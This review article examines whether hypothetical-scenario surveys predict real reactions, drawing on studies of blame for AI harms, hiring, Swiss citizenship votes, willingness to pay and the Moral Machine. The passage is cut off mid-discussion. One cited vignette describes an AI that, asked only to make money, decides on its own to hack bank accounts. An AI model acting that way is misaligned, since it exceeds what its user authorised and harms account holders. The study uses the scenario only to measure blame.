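# How well do hypothetical-scenario studies predict real reactions to AI harms?

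## What scenario studies measure and what would count as a correct prediction

A hypothetical-scenario study is a survey in which people read about an imagined event and report how they would judge it or what they would do. Researchers use these studies to learn whom people blame when artificial intelligence (AI) causes harm, whether they would keep using the system, and what rules they would support. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, report that survey experiments on the ethics of driverless cars, including their own, informed policy recommendations and later legislation. Whether people do what they say they would is a much older question than AI, and economists, psychologists and sociologists have argued over it for decades.

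An invented example of such a scenario might read:

> A pharmacy uses an AI system to check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations. The system misses one. The pharmacist on duty hands over the medicine without checking it again, and the customer spends a week in hospital.

Researchers would write eight versions of this story by combining two options for each of three details. Either the AI or a junior pharmacist makes the first check. The pharmacy's rules either require a second check or let the pharmacist decide whether to do one. The customer either recovers or suffers lasting kidney damage. A computer randomly assigns each participant one version. Participants then rate how much blame each party deserves, from 0 to 100, and say whether they would take their next prescription somewhere else.

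Researchers assign the versions at random, so the readers of the AI version resemble the readers of the human version, on average, in age, politics and everything else. A difference between their average answers therefore comes from the changed detail. This design is a vignette study, which sociologists also call a factorial survey. A conjoint experiment usually presents profiles instead of stories. Participants might see two pharmacies that differ in price, distance, error record and use of AI, and choose one or rate both. Here too, the researchers vary every attribute at random, so they can estimate how much each one affects the choice.

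Changing one detail of a scenario can reverse whom participants blame more. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) gave participants a story about a user, an AI system and hacked bank accounts. When the user told the AI to make money by hacking, participants gave the user 86.7 points of blame out of 100 and the AI 47.4. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack on its own, they gave the user 49.7 points and the AI 73.7. The comparison used groups of 54 and 56 people.

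### Why researchers ask about invented events

Vignettes let researchers ask about harms they could not ethically cause, such as poisonings. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) lists this among the advantages of vignettes, along with access to situations too complicated to stage and the ease of combining many details. Workplace experiments are also hard to arrange, since few employers will assign software to workers at random for a study. Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, therefore wrote 36 short office scenarios and had 248 office workers judge about ten each. On a scale from 1 to 5, the workers' intention to ask a colleague for help was 0.24 points lower on average when AI had helped with the task. Because the scenarios varied AI help at random, it is fairly clear that AI help caused the difference. It is not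 known how much a 0.24-point drop in intention would change how often workers ask colleagues for help in a real office.

Scenario studies can also cover technologies that nobody can use yet. Rahwan and his co-authors start from the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that society has the most power to steer a technology when it knows least about what the technology will do. They cite genetically modified food, which met public opposition in the 1990s that neither companies nor regulators had foreseen. Earlier surveys might have given some warning, though Rahwan and his co-authors concede that nobody can know whether events would have gone differently.

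Many researchers use vignettes to forecast behaviour, not only to record opinion. *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior* (Forster and Neugebauer, 2024) cites a review of 441 such experiments published between 1982 and 2018. In 45 percent of them, researchers aimed to approximate what people actually do, and the share had grown since 2010.

### Stated and revealed preferences

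Economists call what people say they would choose or want a stated preference, such as ticking "I would change pharmacy" in a study. A revealed preference is what people's actual choices show, such as changing pharmacy, given the options and prices they faced. Hypothetical bias is the difference between answers that have no consequences and choices that have real ones. Many economists use the term only for overstatement, typically of what people would pay. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, collected the competing definitions and proposed one that covers bias in either direction, because some studies find that people understate.

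Random assignment gives a vignette study internal validity, meaning that the changed detail caused the difference in answers. External validity is how far a result holds beyond the study. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) divides it into generalization to other persons, settings, treatments and outcomes, and warns that AI makes all four harder because systems change quickly and users differ widely in experience. Hypothetical bias is only one threat to external validity, so a survey free of it could still mislead if it sampled the wrong people or described outdated software.

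To check a scenario study, researchers must compare its answers with a behavioural benchmark, which is a set of real decisions. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) tested both designs this way in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*. No benchmark exists for a technology that hasn't arrived yet. Rahwan and his co-authors point out that while an ordinary experiment becomes less valid as the world changes, theirs can only become valid later, if the technology arrives in roughly the form they imagined.

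### Trust and reliance, blame and liability

Comparisons of surveys with behaviour can confuse trust with reliance. Trust is an attitude toward a system that people report, while reliance is acting on what the system says or does. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) treats trust as a broad impression and reliance as accepting or rejecting advice case by case. Reported trust does not always match reliance. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) describes a 2019 experiment by Kulms and Kopp in which participants tended to report more trust in an adviser that looked more human, but their use of its advice depended mainly on how good the advice was. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) were openly sceptical of AI's competence, citing invented facts and weak mathematics, but still relied on it heavily.

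A person who says "I would follow this advice" has expressed more than an attitude, but this intended reliance is still a survey answer rather than an observed action. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of financial advice, found that people more familiar with a scenario intended to rely on the advice more, while familiarity was less strongly linked to trust. It recommends also recording, where possible, whether people accept, reject or verify the advice.

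Blame is a moral judgment that someone is at fault, and several legal steps separate it from liability, a legal finding that someone must pay or be punished. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the example of an injury worth $100,000 for which a jury puts 1 percent of the fault on the victim. Under the American doctrine of comparative negligence, the victim can recover $99,000. The same jury finding leaves the victim with nothing under contributory negligence, which bars recovery by any victim who is even partly at fault.

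An AI system adds a complication because it is not a legal person and cannot be a defendant. In a study by Nguyen and colleagues, 199 mock jurors first divided fault among the victim, the company running the AI, the user and the AI itself, and 36 percent of them gave the AI a share.

The researchers then told participants that the AI could bear no fault and asked them to divide the blame again. In 27 to 73 percent of the cases where a participant had blamed the AI, depending on how it was calculated, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user. Real verdicts could not show this shift because the form jurors fill in never lists the AI.

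### Five kinds of prediction

"Did the study predict behaviour?" has no single answer, because a study can be right about one thing and wrong about another.

| Kind of prediction | What it concerns | Pharmacy example |
|---|---|---|
| Level | How many people react | 6 percent of customers leave |
| Direction | Which way a factor pushes | More customers leave after an AI error than after a human one |
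| Ranking | Which factors matter most | The severity of the injury matters more than who made the check |
| Individual | Which persons react | The customers who said they would leave are the ones who leave |
| Duration | How long the reaction lasts | Departures return to normal after three months |

Suppose 60 percent of people who read about an AI error say they would leave the pharmacy, compared with 40 percent of those who read about a human error, while in real pharmacies 6 percent leave after an AI error and 4 percent after a human one. The study predicts the direction of the difference correctly, so it has detected algorithm aversion, the preference for a human over an algorithm that performs as well or better. But it overstates the share who leave by a factor of ten. A branch with 5,000 customers that relied on the study would expect to lose 3,000 of them after an AI error, when it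 would actually lose 300.

Whether the study got the size of the effect right depends on whether the two kinds of error are compared as a ratio or as a difference. The AI error's effect is 1.5 times as large as the other error's in both the survey and the pharmacies, but the difference is 20 percentage points in the survey and 2 in the pharmacies. A manager could use the study to decide which kind of error to guard against first, but not to decide how many staff to keep. Haghani and colleagues found a similar split in many studies of consumer and policy choices, where people misstated whether they would buy at all, or how much they would pay in total, but traded one attribute against another much as they did in real choices.

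Individual answers can also be poor predictions. If 100 readers of the AI version behaved like the real customers, 60 would say they were leaving and 6 would leave, so at least 54 would have mispredicted their own behavior. This can happen even when the predicted overall rate is correct, because the 6 percent who say they would leave may not be the 6 percent who do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's reported reliance on an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, so reported reliance accounted for only about 18 percent of the variation between people.

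### Why answers and actions part

Ticking a box to say you would change pharmacy is much easier than changing, which takes an afternoon and perhaps a longer drive. Haghani and colleagues distinguish two problems: the answer has no financial effect on the respondent, and the respondent may doubt that it will influence any policy. Both give respondents less reason to think hard or be truthful. Respondents who do expect someone to act on the results may misstate their answers on purpose, for instance by understating what they would pay so that a company keeps its price low.

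People also want to look good to the researcher and to themselves, and scenarios about harm make this easy because one answer sounds right. Placing the sensitive detail among several others reduces the problem somewhat, but Forster and Neugebauer note that respondents still tend to pay more attention to it than to the rest.

A short vignette leaves out most of what a real customer would know. The pharmacy vignette, for example, omits whether the AI had caught a thousand earlier mistakes and whether the chain apologised. Readers fill in the missing facts, so two people who read the same vignette may be judging different events. Rahwan and colleagues suspect that some readers take these facts from science fiction.

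Scenario studies draw attention to the details they include. The vignette names the AI in its first sentence, and participants are asked about it right after reading, whereas a real customer at the counter may never learn that software checked the prescription. Nguyen and colleagues asked each mock juror whether it was true or false that the AI system had any fault, a question that someone following the same case in the news might not have considered. This emphasis probably inflates the apparent importance of AI in many studies, including well-run ones.

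Most respondents have never been in the situation they are asked to imagine. Psychologists describe a hot–cold empathy gap, in which calm people underestimate how much fear, pain or anger will change what they want. In an experiment by Kang and Camerer that Haghani and colleagues review, participants paid more to avoid eating an unpleasant food when the choice was real than they had offered when it was imaginary. Anger after a real injury could likewise be stronger than a survey suggests. Respondents without experience may also imagine the wrong technology. Surveys on nanotechnology about twenty years ago asked how people felt about using it to enhance their minds, and the field did not develop that way.

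Finally, respondents answer alone, while in real situations jurors deliberate, customers talk to their neighbours, and employees watch their colleagues. Chow and colleagues cite research in which workers' decisions to ask for help depended more on norms about helping than on the task or their self-esteem. Attitudes can also change across a whole society, as when the COVID-19 pandemic made people more willing to accept care robots.

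People tend to overstate their reactions when their answers have no consequences or let them display their morals, while the empathy gap can make them understate their reactions, so no single correction will turn survey percentages into forecasts. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* gives theoretical grounds for expecting intentions to match behaviour more closely when the personal risk is low, so studies of serious harm may predict behaviour less well.

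### Records of real behaviour have flaws of their own

Customers who dislike AI may have left the pharmacy before the error, so those who remain are probably more tolerant of it, and their calm is weak evidence of how other people would react. Real events also lack a control group. A rival shop may have opened across the street in the week of the error, and nobody can observe the same week without the error.

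Real and mock jurors can appear to behave differently for reasons that are hard to identify. Some American states deny compensation to a victim who bears more than half the fault. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study of real verdicts in which juries in such states were less likely to put a victim above that line than juries in states without the rule. It looks as if jurors adjust their findings so that the victim still gets compensation. Yet when the researchers explained rules of this type to their mock jurors and showed them the sums at stake, few changed their findings enough to move anyone across a threshold. Neither the verdicts nor the experiment alone can explain the difference. The states may differ in other ways that affect verdicts, or mock jurors may not feel the same pressure to protect the victim's compensation, since they have no injured person in the room and no fellow jurors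 to persuade them.

Behavioural records can also omit the reaction being studied. Logs of real chatbot conversations show what users typed next but, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) observes, mostly not what they believed or later decided. When people report their own past choices, poor memory and vanity can again distort the answers.

For a fair test, Forster and Neugebauer argue, the survey and the benchmark should ideally differ only in that one measures an intention and the other an act, with the same people, information and form of decision in both. Few comparisons come near this. Haghani and colleagues rank choice data by realism, using drivers' choice of route as their example. From least to most realistic, the sources are an online questionnaire, a driving simulator with real tolls, assigned trips in the driver's own car, routes that drivers report or a device in the car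 records, and phone-network data on ordinary journeys. Of the studies they reviewed, 39 took their benchmark from the second level, where the stakes are real but the setting is still a laboratory. Only 7 used undisturbed everyday behaviour.

Research on trust in AI is often even further removed from real encounters. Alipour and colleagues reviewed 53 studies of robots, avatars and other artificial agents. All concerned the uncanny valley, the unease that people may feel at something almost human, so the figures may not hold for research on AI in general. In 41 of the studies, participants only looked at images or videos of the agent. In 46, they reported their own trust. The other 7 recorded a decision, such as how much virtual money, up to $100, a participant would entrust to a robot after seeing only a picture of its face. People interacted with a robot in real time in only two of those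 7, and both studies assessed the robot's competence. None of the 53 measured trust through behaviour in a live encounter.

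## Tests outside AI: citizenship votes, job applications and willingness to pay

Outside AI, researchers have compared survey answers with closely resembling real decisions, with mixed results. In a Swiss survey, respondents rejected the same kinds of immigrants that voters had refused as citizens. In Germany, employers favoured applicants with German names when real applications arrived, but employers from the same companies showed no such preference in a survey eight weeks later.

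### Swiss votes on citizenship

Until 2003, residents of some Swiss municipalities voted on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Before each vote they received a leaflet describing the applicant's age, sex, education, country of origin, language skills and integration into Swiss life. They voted by secret ballot, and applicants with more yes than no votes became citizens.

These votes are an unusually good benchmark of real behaviour because Hainmueller and colleagues knew what voters had read about each applicant and could put the same information in a survey. By contrast, researchers can rarely tell which feature led a shopper to pick one product over another. The ballots were also secret, so voters could discriminate without anyone knowing.

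In 2014 the researchers surveyed a random sample of 1,979 Swiss citizens from the municipalities that had held such votes. They analysed the answers of people aged 30 or over who said they had taken part in the votes. Each respondent judged invented applicants on ten screens, in one of five formats.

To compare the survey with the votes, the researchers estimated how much each applicant characteristic changed the rejection rate in both. In the votes, for example, the rejection rate for applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia was 15 to 19 percentage points higher than for otherwise similar applicants from the Netherlands. For each of 21 such effects, the researchers calculated a survey format's error as the difference between the effect in the survey and the effect in the votes.

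| Format | What respondents saw | Average error (points) | Largest error (points) | Respondents who accepted everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired conjoint | Two applicants side by side in a table, to accept or reject separately | 2 | 9 | 56% |
| Paired vignette | Two applicants in short paragraphs, to accept or reject separately | 3 | 15 | 63% |
| Forced-choice conjoint | Two applicants side by side in a table, with one to choose | 4 | 21 | Not possible |
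| Single vignette | One applicant in a short paragraph | 4 | 17 | 72% |
| Single conjoint | One applicant in a table | 5 | 19 | 70% |

The average errors understate how much the formats differed. Only origin had a large effect on the votes. A high level of education lowered the rejection rate by about 3 points, and sex and age had almost no effect. A survey could therefore miss the effect of origin and still have a small average error. The single vignette showed no clear penalty for any country of origin, yet it was off by only 4 points on average. The paired conjoint reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants almost exactly, which is better evidence for it than its average error of 2 points.

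The single vignette's poor performance is surprising because it looked the most like the leaflets. Hainmueller and colleagues think that people who saw one applicant at a time paid less attention, and many of them accepted everyone. Respondents who accept everyone show no reaction to origin, so if half do this, a 20-point penalty among the other half shrinks to 10 points overall. This explanation is plausible, but respondents who saw pairs judged twice as many applicants and so had more chances to reject one. Fewer of them would probably have accepted everyone even if they had paid no more attention.

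The researchers also gave the forced-choice format to students and staff at a university in Zurich. They penalised German and Austrian applicants but not Turkish or Yugoslav ones, and the largest error rose to 28 points. Nobody knows how these students and staff would have voted, so they may have answered honestly, but their answers were still a poor guide to how the municipalities' voters had behaved.

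The Swiss study supports using a well-designed survey to predict the direction and ranking of effects, but not overall rates. The paired conjoint implied a rejection rate of 21 percent, while the real rate was 37 percent. An adviser using the survey could have warned Turkish applicants that they faced the greatest obstacle, but would have overestimated everyone's chances.

The researchers could not check predictions about individuals because the ballots were secret. They did not set out to test how long the effect of origin lasts, but it seems to have persisted, since the survey took place more than ten years after the last vote.

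### German employers and job applicants

Researchers often use factorial surveys to study hiring. Forster and Neugebauer tested whether the answers match what employers do. Between February and November 2022, they sent one fictitious application to each of 3,002 German companies that were advertising apprenticeships. They randomly varied whether applicants had a German or a Turkish name and whether they had dropped out of higher education.

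Eight weeks later, the researchers invited the same companies to an online survey without mentioning the earlier application. Employers at 480 companies completed it. Each read cover letters, CVs and school certificates for eight invented applicants, shortened from the original documents, and chose which applicants to invite.

A Turkish name lowered an applicant's chance of an invitation by 7 percentage points in the real applications but made no difference in the survey. The survey was also wrong about education. Dropping out lowered an applicant's chances by 5 points in the survey but raised them by 2.8 points in the real applications, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. Forster and Neugebauer had expected employers to hide ethnic discrimination, which is illegal, and to be more open about education.

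The overall invitation rates were close, at 54 percent for the real applications and 59 percent in the survey. This is the reverse of the Swiss result, where the survey matched the effects but not the overall level. The similar rates may be partly luck, because some of the survey's applicants had a lower school certificate than anyone in the field experiment.

Forster and Neugebauer then looked for conditions under which the survey would better predict real behaviour. To identify employers who liked to present themselves favourably, they asked how far employers agreed with statements such as "In an argument, I always remain factual and objective". They also compared employers who spent more or less time on each applicant, and those who took surveys more or less seriously. The survey showed no penalty for a Turkish name in any of these groups.

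The survey results did not match employers' responses to the real applications any better when the researchers used only the first applicant each employer saw, only employers who made hiring decisions alone, or only the 61 percent of employers who found the applicants realistic. Only 16 percent of the companies had answered the survey, and these might have been the ones that discriminated least. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using only the real applications to those companies. The mismatch remained, although the small number of applications made this comparison less precise.

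They conclude that factorial surveys are unsuitable for studying hiring behaviour. That is a strong conclusion to draw from apprenticeships in one country, but two earlier hiring studies they cite support it. In one, employers who told a telephone interviewer that they were open to hiring former offenders did not act accordingly when such people applied.

### Actions that take effort

Some actions are so easy that nearly anyone who intends to do them can. Petzold and Wolbring, in *What Can We Learn From Factorial Surveys About Human Behavior?*, tested one with 280 students in Mannheim. Half received an email that was obviously meant for someone else, awarding a scholarship that the intended recipient had to accept within a month. The other half saw a picture of the email and rated how likely they would be to point out the mistake. Students said they would definitely reply in 66.5 percent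 of the survey answers, but only 37.9 percent of those who received the email replied.

In both groups, students were more willing to help when the scholarship was worth €897 a month than when it was worth €100. The intended recipient's name, German or Arabic, made no clear difference in either group. The survey correctly predicted the direction of the effects but was far off on students' overall willingness to help. But with only 140 students in each group, the researchers could have missed real differences in the size of the effects.

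Stated willingness predicted behaviour less well when the request took more work. In *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* (2025), researchers asked Hungarian internet users how willing they would be to give their social media data to a research project, and nine months later asked the same people to do it. Of the 769 eligible people, 62 percent consented and 21 percent completed the donation. Among those who had given the highest willingness rating, 35 percent donated, compared with 8 percent of those who had given the lowest. The ratings therefore gave some indication of who would donate, but most people who had given the highest rating did not.

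The characteristics that predicted stated willingness also differed from those that predicted donation. People with open personalities said they were more willing, but they were no more likely to donate. Education had no clear effect on stated willingness, yet fewer than 10 percent of the least educated donated, compared with more than 30 percent of people with degrees. Participants had to request files from Facebook and Google, download them and upload them again, which better-educated people may have found easier. Donating therefore depended partly on whether people could manage the task, which the vignettes didn't measure.

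The study closest to AI harms concerns land disputes in rural China. Whiting and Ma (2020), in *Validating Vignette Designs with Real-world Data*, surveyed 1,897 residents of three provinces. They compared what people said they would do in a vignette about a violation of their land rights with what people who had experienced a violation reported doing. The vignettes substantially overstated how many people would take action, especially costly action such as petitioning the government or going to court. The vignettes and the reported behavior also led to different conclusions about whether political connections and knowledge of the law make people more likely to act.

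The comparison is less tightly controlled than the German one. People who have lost land may differ from those who only imagine losing it, and their grievances may have been milder or more serious than the one in the vignette. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt surveys in which many people say they would sue a company whose AI harmed them.

### What people say they would pay

Economists have compared stated and actual payments since the 1970s. In *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, Murphy, Allen and colleagues combined 28 studies that measured both in the same way, for a total of 83 comparisons. For each comparison, they divided the hypothetical amount by the actual amount, so a ratio of 2 means people said they would pay twice as much as they did. The median ratio was 1.35. The mean was 2.60 because a few comparisons had very high ratios, the largest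 being 25. The ten highest ratios averaged 10.3, and the other 73 averaged 1.54. Murphy and colleagues could not find what the extreme cases had in common.

The choice between the median and the mean ratio can change a decision. For example, a pharmacy chain might ask customers what they would pay each year for a guarantee that a human pharmacist will check every prescription, and get an average answer of $27. Dividing by the median ratio gives $20, and dividing by the mean ratio gives about $10. If the extra checks cost $15 per customer, the chain would gain $5 per customer by the first estimate and lose about $5 by the second.

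The lower figure is probably the better guess. Murphy and colleagues found that people overstate more when the amounts are larger. Their simplest model predicts an actual payment of $3.89 when people say $7.18, but only $10.24 when they say $26.55. The ratio for a pharmacy guarantee could be quite different from that for the goods in their studies. Other meta-analyses cited by Haghani and colleagues give ratios from 1.2 to 3.13.

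These ratios apply only to amounts of money. Murphy and colleagues left out studies that reported only how many people said yes, so there is no basis for dividing the share of customers who say they would leave a pharmacy by 1.35.

Haghani and colleagues reviewed 57 studies of choice experiments, a type of conjoint experiment, and found that evidence of hypothetical bias varied by field. In health, seven of ten studies found little or no bias, and nine of the ten used real decisions as their benchmark, such as which medicines doctors prescribed. In consumer research, 11 of 18 found strong evidence of bias, and studies of environmental goods were divided.

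Twelve of 14 transport studies found significant bias, and in many of them people understated what they would pay. In one laboratory experiment, participants faced identical choices about unexpected waiting, with real delays and payments in one version and imaginary ones in the other. They valued their time in the imaginary version at 70 percent of its value in the real one.

Some studies in the review suggest that harm and morality are especially hard to study with surveys. Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter found that people overstated what they would give to a wildlife campaign, but found no significant bias when the choice was about a voucher for themselves. In a food experiment by Aoki and colleagues, information about health risks affected hypothetical choices more than real ones, while information about taste mattered more when participants had to buy and eat the food.

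The review also includes a rare test of how long predictions stay accurate. Araña and León used a choice experiment to predict the market shares of products from companies with different records on social responsibility. The predictions were very accurate at first, but the real market shares later changed in ways they had not covered.

### Why the studies disagree

The Swiss and German studies give little support to the idea that a survey predicts behaviour better when it looks more like the real decision. The single vignette resembled the Swiss leaflets most closely but was among the worst formats for predicting the votes. The German employers saw applications very similar to the real ones and still answered differently.

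Familiarity with the decision may explain the good results in health, where many respondents were patients and doctors answering about treatments they knew. But familiarity is not enough, because 94 percent of the German respondents were responsible for hiring, alone or with colleagues, and their answers were still misleading.

The sensitivity of the topic can't explain the difference between the two countries either. Swiss respondents were willing to reject Turkish applicants in a survey, even though the Swiss constitution prohibits discrimination by origin. German employers' answers wrongly showed no bias against Turkish names, but their answers about education, a much less sensitive subject, were wrong too. Sensitivity probably matters more for overall levels, such as acceptance rates and donation amounts, since a wish to look good can lead people to accept every immigrant or promise a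 large donation.

The evidence on survey design is also inconsistent. Comparing applicants side by side seemed to improve the survey's predictions in Switzerland but did not in Germany, where employers made their final choices from a list of all eight applicants. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose between options than when they named a price, but a later meta-analysis by Schmidt and Bijmolt, cited by Haghani and colleagues, found more overstatement with indirect methods such as choice experiments.

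Petzold and Wolbring's explanation is that surveys can identify what influences behaviour if people feel little social pressure to give a particular answer, or if doing the socially approved thing is easy in real life. They class the Swiss votes as a case with little social pressure. This is hard to accept, since Hainmueller and colleagues considered the votes a difficult test because naturalisation was such a sensitive issue.

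An explanation based on how much time, effort or money an action takes fits the results better. Rejecting someone on a ballot takes no more effort than accepting them, so a voter's opinion can decide the vote much as it decides a survey answer. Pointing out a misdirected email is also easy. Interviewing an applicant takes a company's time, and going to court takes money and persistence, so these decisions depend on much more than opinion. Forster and Neugebauer suggest that these demands may explain their poor result. If they are right, scenario studies should be better at showing what would influence a vote on AI regulation than what would lead people to sue after an AI error.

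Surveys can misjudge how common a response will be even when it demands little of people. They were far off on both the Swiss rejection rate and the number of students who replied. The idea that demanding actions are harder to predict also came after many of the results it is meant to explain, and none of these studies varied only how demanding an action was. The most direct evidence for it comes from Whiting and Ma, who asked about several responses to the same kind of grievance and found the greatest overstatement for the more demanding ones.

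## The Moral Machine and experiments with real electric shocks

The best-known scenario study about AI cannot be checked against votes or job applications. Visitors to the Moral Machine website decided whom a driverless car should kill when it could not save everyone. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues published the results as *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) and defended them two years later in a reply to two critics. Their team included Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, who have since argued for surveying people about technologies before they arrive.

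Each visitor saw 13 pairs of accidents and picked one from each pair. For example, the car might either stay on course and kill three elderly pedestrians or swerve and kill two children riding inside. The accidents differed along nine dimensions: humans or pets, many lives or few, young or old, people crossing legally or illegally, pedestrians or passengers, women or men, fit or unfit, high or low social status, and whether the car swerved or stayed on course.

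The Moral Machine was therefore a conjoint experiment. For each dimension, the researchers calculated how much more often visitors spared one kind of character than the other, averaging over everything else in the scene. If visitors choosing between young and old had spared the young 70 percent of the time and the old 30 percent, the effect of age would have been 40 percentage points. Millions of people took part, and the main analysis used 35.2 million observations.

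Visitors strongly preferred to save humans over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, and people crossing legally over people crossing illegally. They also favoured high-status characters. They had weak preferences for saving women, fit people and pedestrians, and for keeping the car on course.

### Adding an option to treat people equally

Moral Machine visitors who wanted cars to ignore sex, age and status could not say so. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that this was why people appeared to want unequal treatment. They asked 2,352 people, in samples that roughly mirrored the American and British populations, about eight of the nine dimensions, leaving out pets. About half, chosen at random, had two options, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. The others could also choose to treat the lives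 of men and women equally.

When people had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7 percent chose women, but when they could also choose equal treatment, 97.9 percent did. About 80 percent wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save many people or few.

Both figures about men and women can be accurate. A forced choice records weak and strong preferences alike, so 87.7 percent is the share of people who lean even slightly towards saving women. In the Moral Machine, people weighed sex alongside other details, such as the number of lives at stake, and it rarely determined their choice.

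Awad and colleagues replied that the wording unfairly favored the third option. The wording of the other two options included killing, while the third referred only to treating lives equally. They wrote that the third option could just as accurately have been described as a car that would "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", and that fewer people would then have chosen it.

Bigman and Gray partly anticipated this objection. In another survey, they gave 843 Americans a third option, in which the car decided whom to save and whom to kill without considering their personal features. Large majorities still chose this option when people differed in sex (92.6 percent), fitness (88.8 percent) or status (84.7 percent), but 53.1 percent now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. Awad and colleagues point out that support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points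 on half of the questions. The new wording may not explain the whole drop, because the participants also differed. The first survey used British and American samples built to resemble the population, while the second used whoever signed up on an American online panel.

The reply also included unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After their 13 decisions, visitors could open a page with one slider for each dimension and set how much it should count. The middle of the age slider, for example, meant that age should make no difference. Among 585,531 people who used the page, the preferences for humans, more lives, the young and legal crossers remained strong. For sex, fitness, pedestrians and staying on course, the most common answer was that the dimension should make no difference.

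Each slider started at an estimate of the visitor's own preference, based on the 13 decisions, and this may have pulled answers towards the original results. To check this, Awad and colleagues looked only at visitors who had moved the slider in question, and found the same pattern. But these visitors had just made the 13 decisions, and some may have wanted to stay consistent with them.

| Format | Men or women | Young or old | High or low status |
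|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine accidents | Weak preference for women | Strong preference for the young | Preference for high status |
| Two options | 87.7% save women | Most save the young | Most save high status |
| Three options | 97.9% treat equally | About 80% treat equally | Most treat equally |
| Sliders | Equality most common | Most favour the young | Equality most common |

One person could give all of these answers about age without contradicting themselves. Someone who thinks a child's life should count slightly more than an elderly person's could choose equality in the three-option survey, because the other two options are extreme policies further from their view. With a slider, the same person could move it a little towards the child.

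Awad and colleagues argue that people who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it themselves. Every pair of accidents differed in at least two ways, so a visitor could always decide on some other basis. If millions had done so, age would have ended up at the bottom of the ranking. Their slider data weaken this argument, because visitors favoured high-status characters in the accidents but asked for equal treatment on the sliders. People evidently do not always apply the neutrality they want from a car, and Awad and colleagues accept that visitors would probably be unhappy to see a car act on the status bias.

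The better format is the one that more closely resembles the decision being predicted. Lawmakers can forbid programming cars to use age or sex, and the German ethics code for automated driving already opposes distinctions based on personal features. A survey meant to inform such a law should include that option. Bigman and Gray came closest to doing this when they asked 993 Americans which of two cars should be allowed on the road. One was programmed to use only facts about the situation, such as how many people were in danger, and the other also used age, sex and status. The first car got 89.9 percent of the votes. The Moral Machine is more useful for learning how people rank conflicting considerations, such as saving a child or saving two adults.

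### Why crashes cannot settle the dispute

Awad and colleagues wrote in 2020 that researchers could not yet record consumers' real choices. People can now ride in driverless cars, but ordering one does not show whether a passenger thinks it should spare the young. A crash would be informative only if the car had detected two groups of people, had been unable to save both, and had chosen between them for a reason that investigators could reconstruct. Even then, the public would be reacting to a single accident, and their reaction would be mixed with views about whether it should have happened at all. Blame after real crashes is a separate question, because those cases involve mistakes by drivers and software.

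In the closest available test, a person makes the choice instead of a car, and the harm is milder than death. In a sacrificial dilemma, someone can spare several victims by harming one person who was safe. The classic example is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Philosophers call it consequentialist to choose the smaller total harm, and deontological to refuse because actively harming someone is wrong. Psychologists have presented people with such dilemmas for decades, nearly always as stories.

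### One mouse or five

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, built a version of the trolley dilemma that looked real. First, 208 students at Ghent University in Belgium rated online how morally appropriate each option was in ten imaginary dilemmas. One to two weeks later, they were due at the laboratory one at a time. Fifteen didn't come and one withdrew on seeing the equipment, which left 192.

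Each student saw two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. The experimenter said that the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards. Another 83 students read a description of the same situation and said whether they would press the button.

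In the laboratory, 84 percent pressed the button, but only 66 percent of the readers said they would. The survey correctly predicted that most people would press it, but overstated the share who would do nothing by a factor of two. Pressing a button takes almost no effort, so the obstacles that seem to explain overstatement in other fields, such as the time and money needed to go to court, cannot explain this gap.

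Bostyn and colleagues also tested whether the ten imaginary dilemmas predicted individual choices, by scoring each student's preference for consequentialist answers. Among the readers, a one-unit rise in this score multiplied the odds of saying "I would press" by 2.14. Among the students facing the cages, it multiplied the odds of pressing by only 1.35, an effect too small to distinguish from chance. Measures of empathy, psychopathy and enjoyment of hard thinking did not predict who pressed either, although some of them were related to answers on the imaginary dilemmas.

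The score from the imaginary dilemmas did not determine what the students did, but it predicted how they experienced the decision. Students with stronger consequentialist preferences pressed sooner, had fewer doubts and felt less uncomfortable.

Some of the gap between 66 and 84 percent may come from the setting. The students in the laboratory had a running timer and an experimenter in the room, while the readers had neither. Many students also had doubts about the shocks. They said afterwards that they had been, on average, 55 percent certain that the machine would not deliver any. But only 12 had been completely certain, and leaving them out did not change the results. Most students also reported strong discomfort, which suggests they did not think the whole thing was a trick.

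### What the critics disputed

Four commentaries followed in the same journal. The most basic objection was that Bostyn and colleagues had not tested the relationship they set out to test. Most researchers who use sacrificial dilemmas want to know which actions people consider right, but nobody in the mouse experiment said whether pressing the button was right. The readers predicted their own behaviour, and the score from the ten dilemmas measured a general preference. The experiment would not have detected whether a student pressed the button while thinking it wrong, or thought it right but failed to act.

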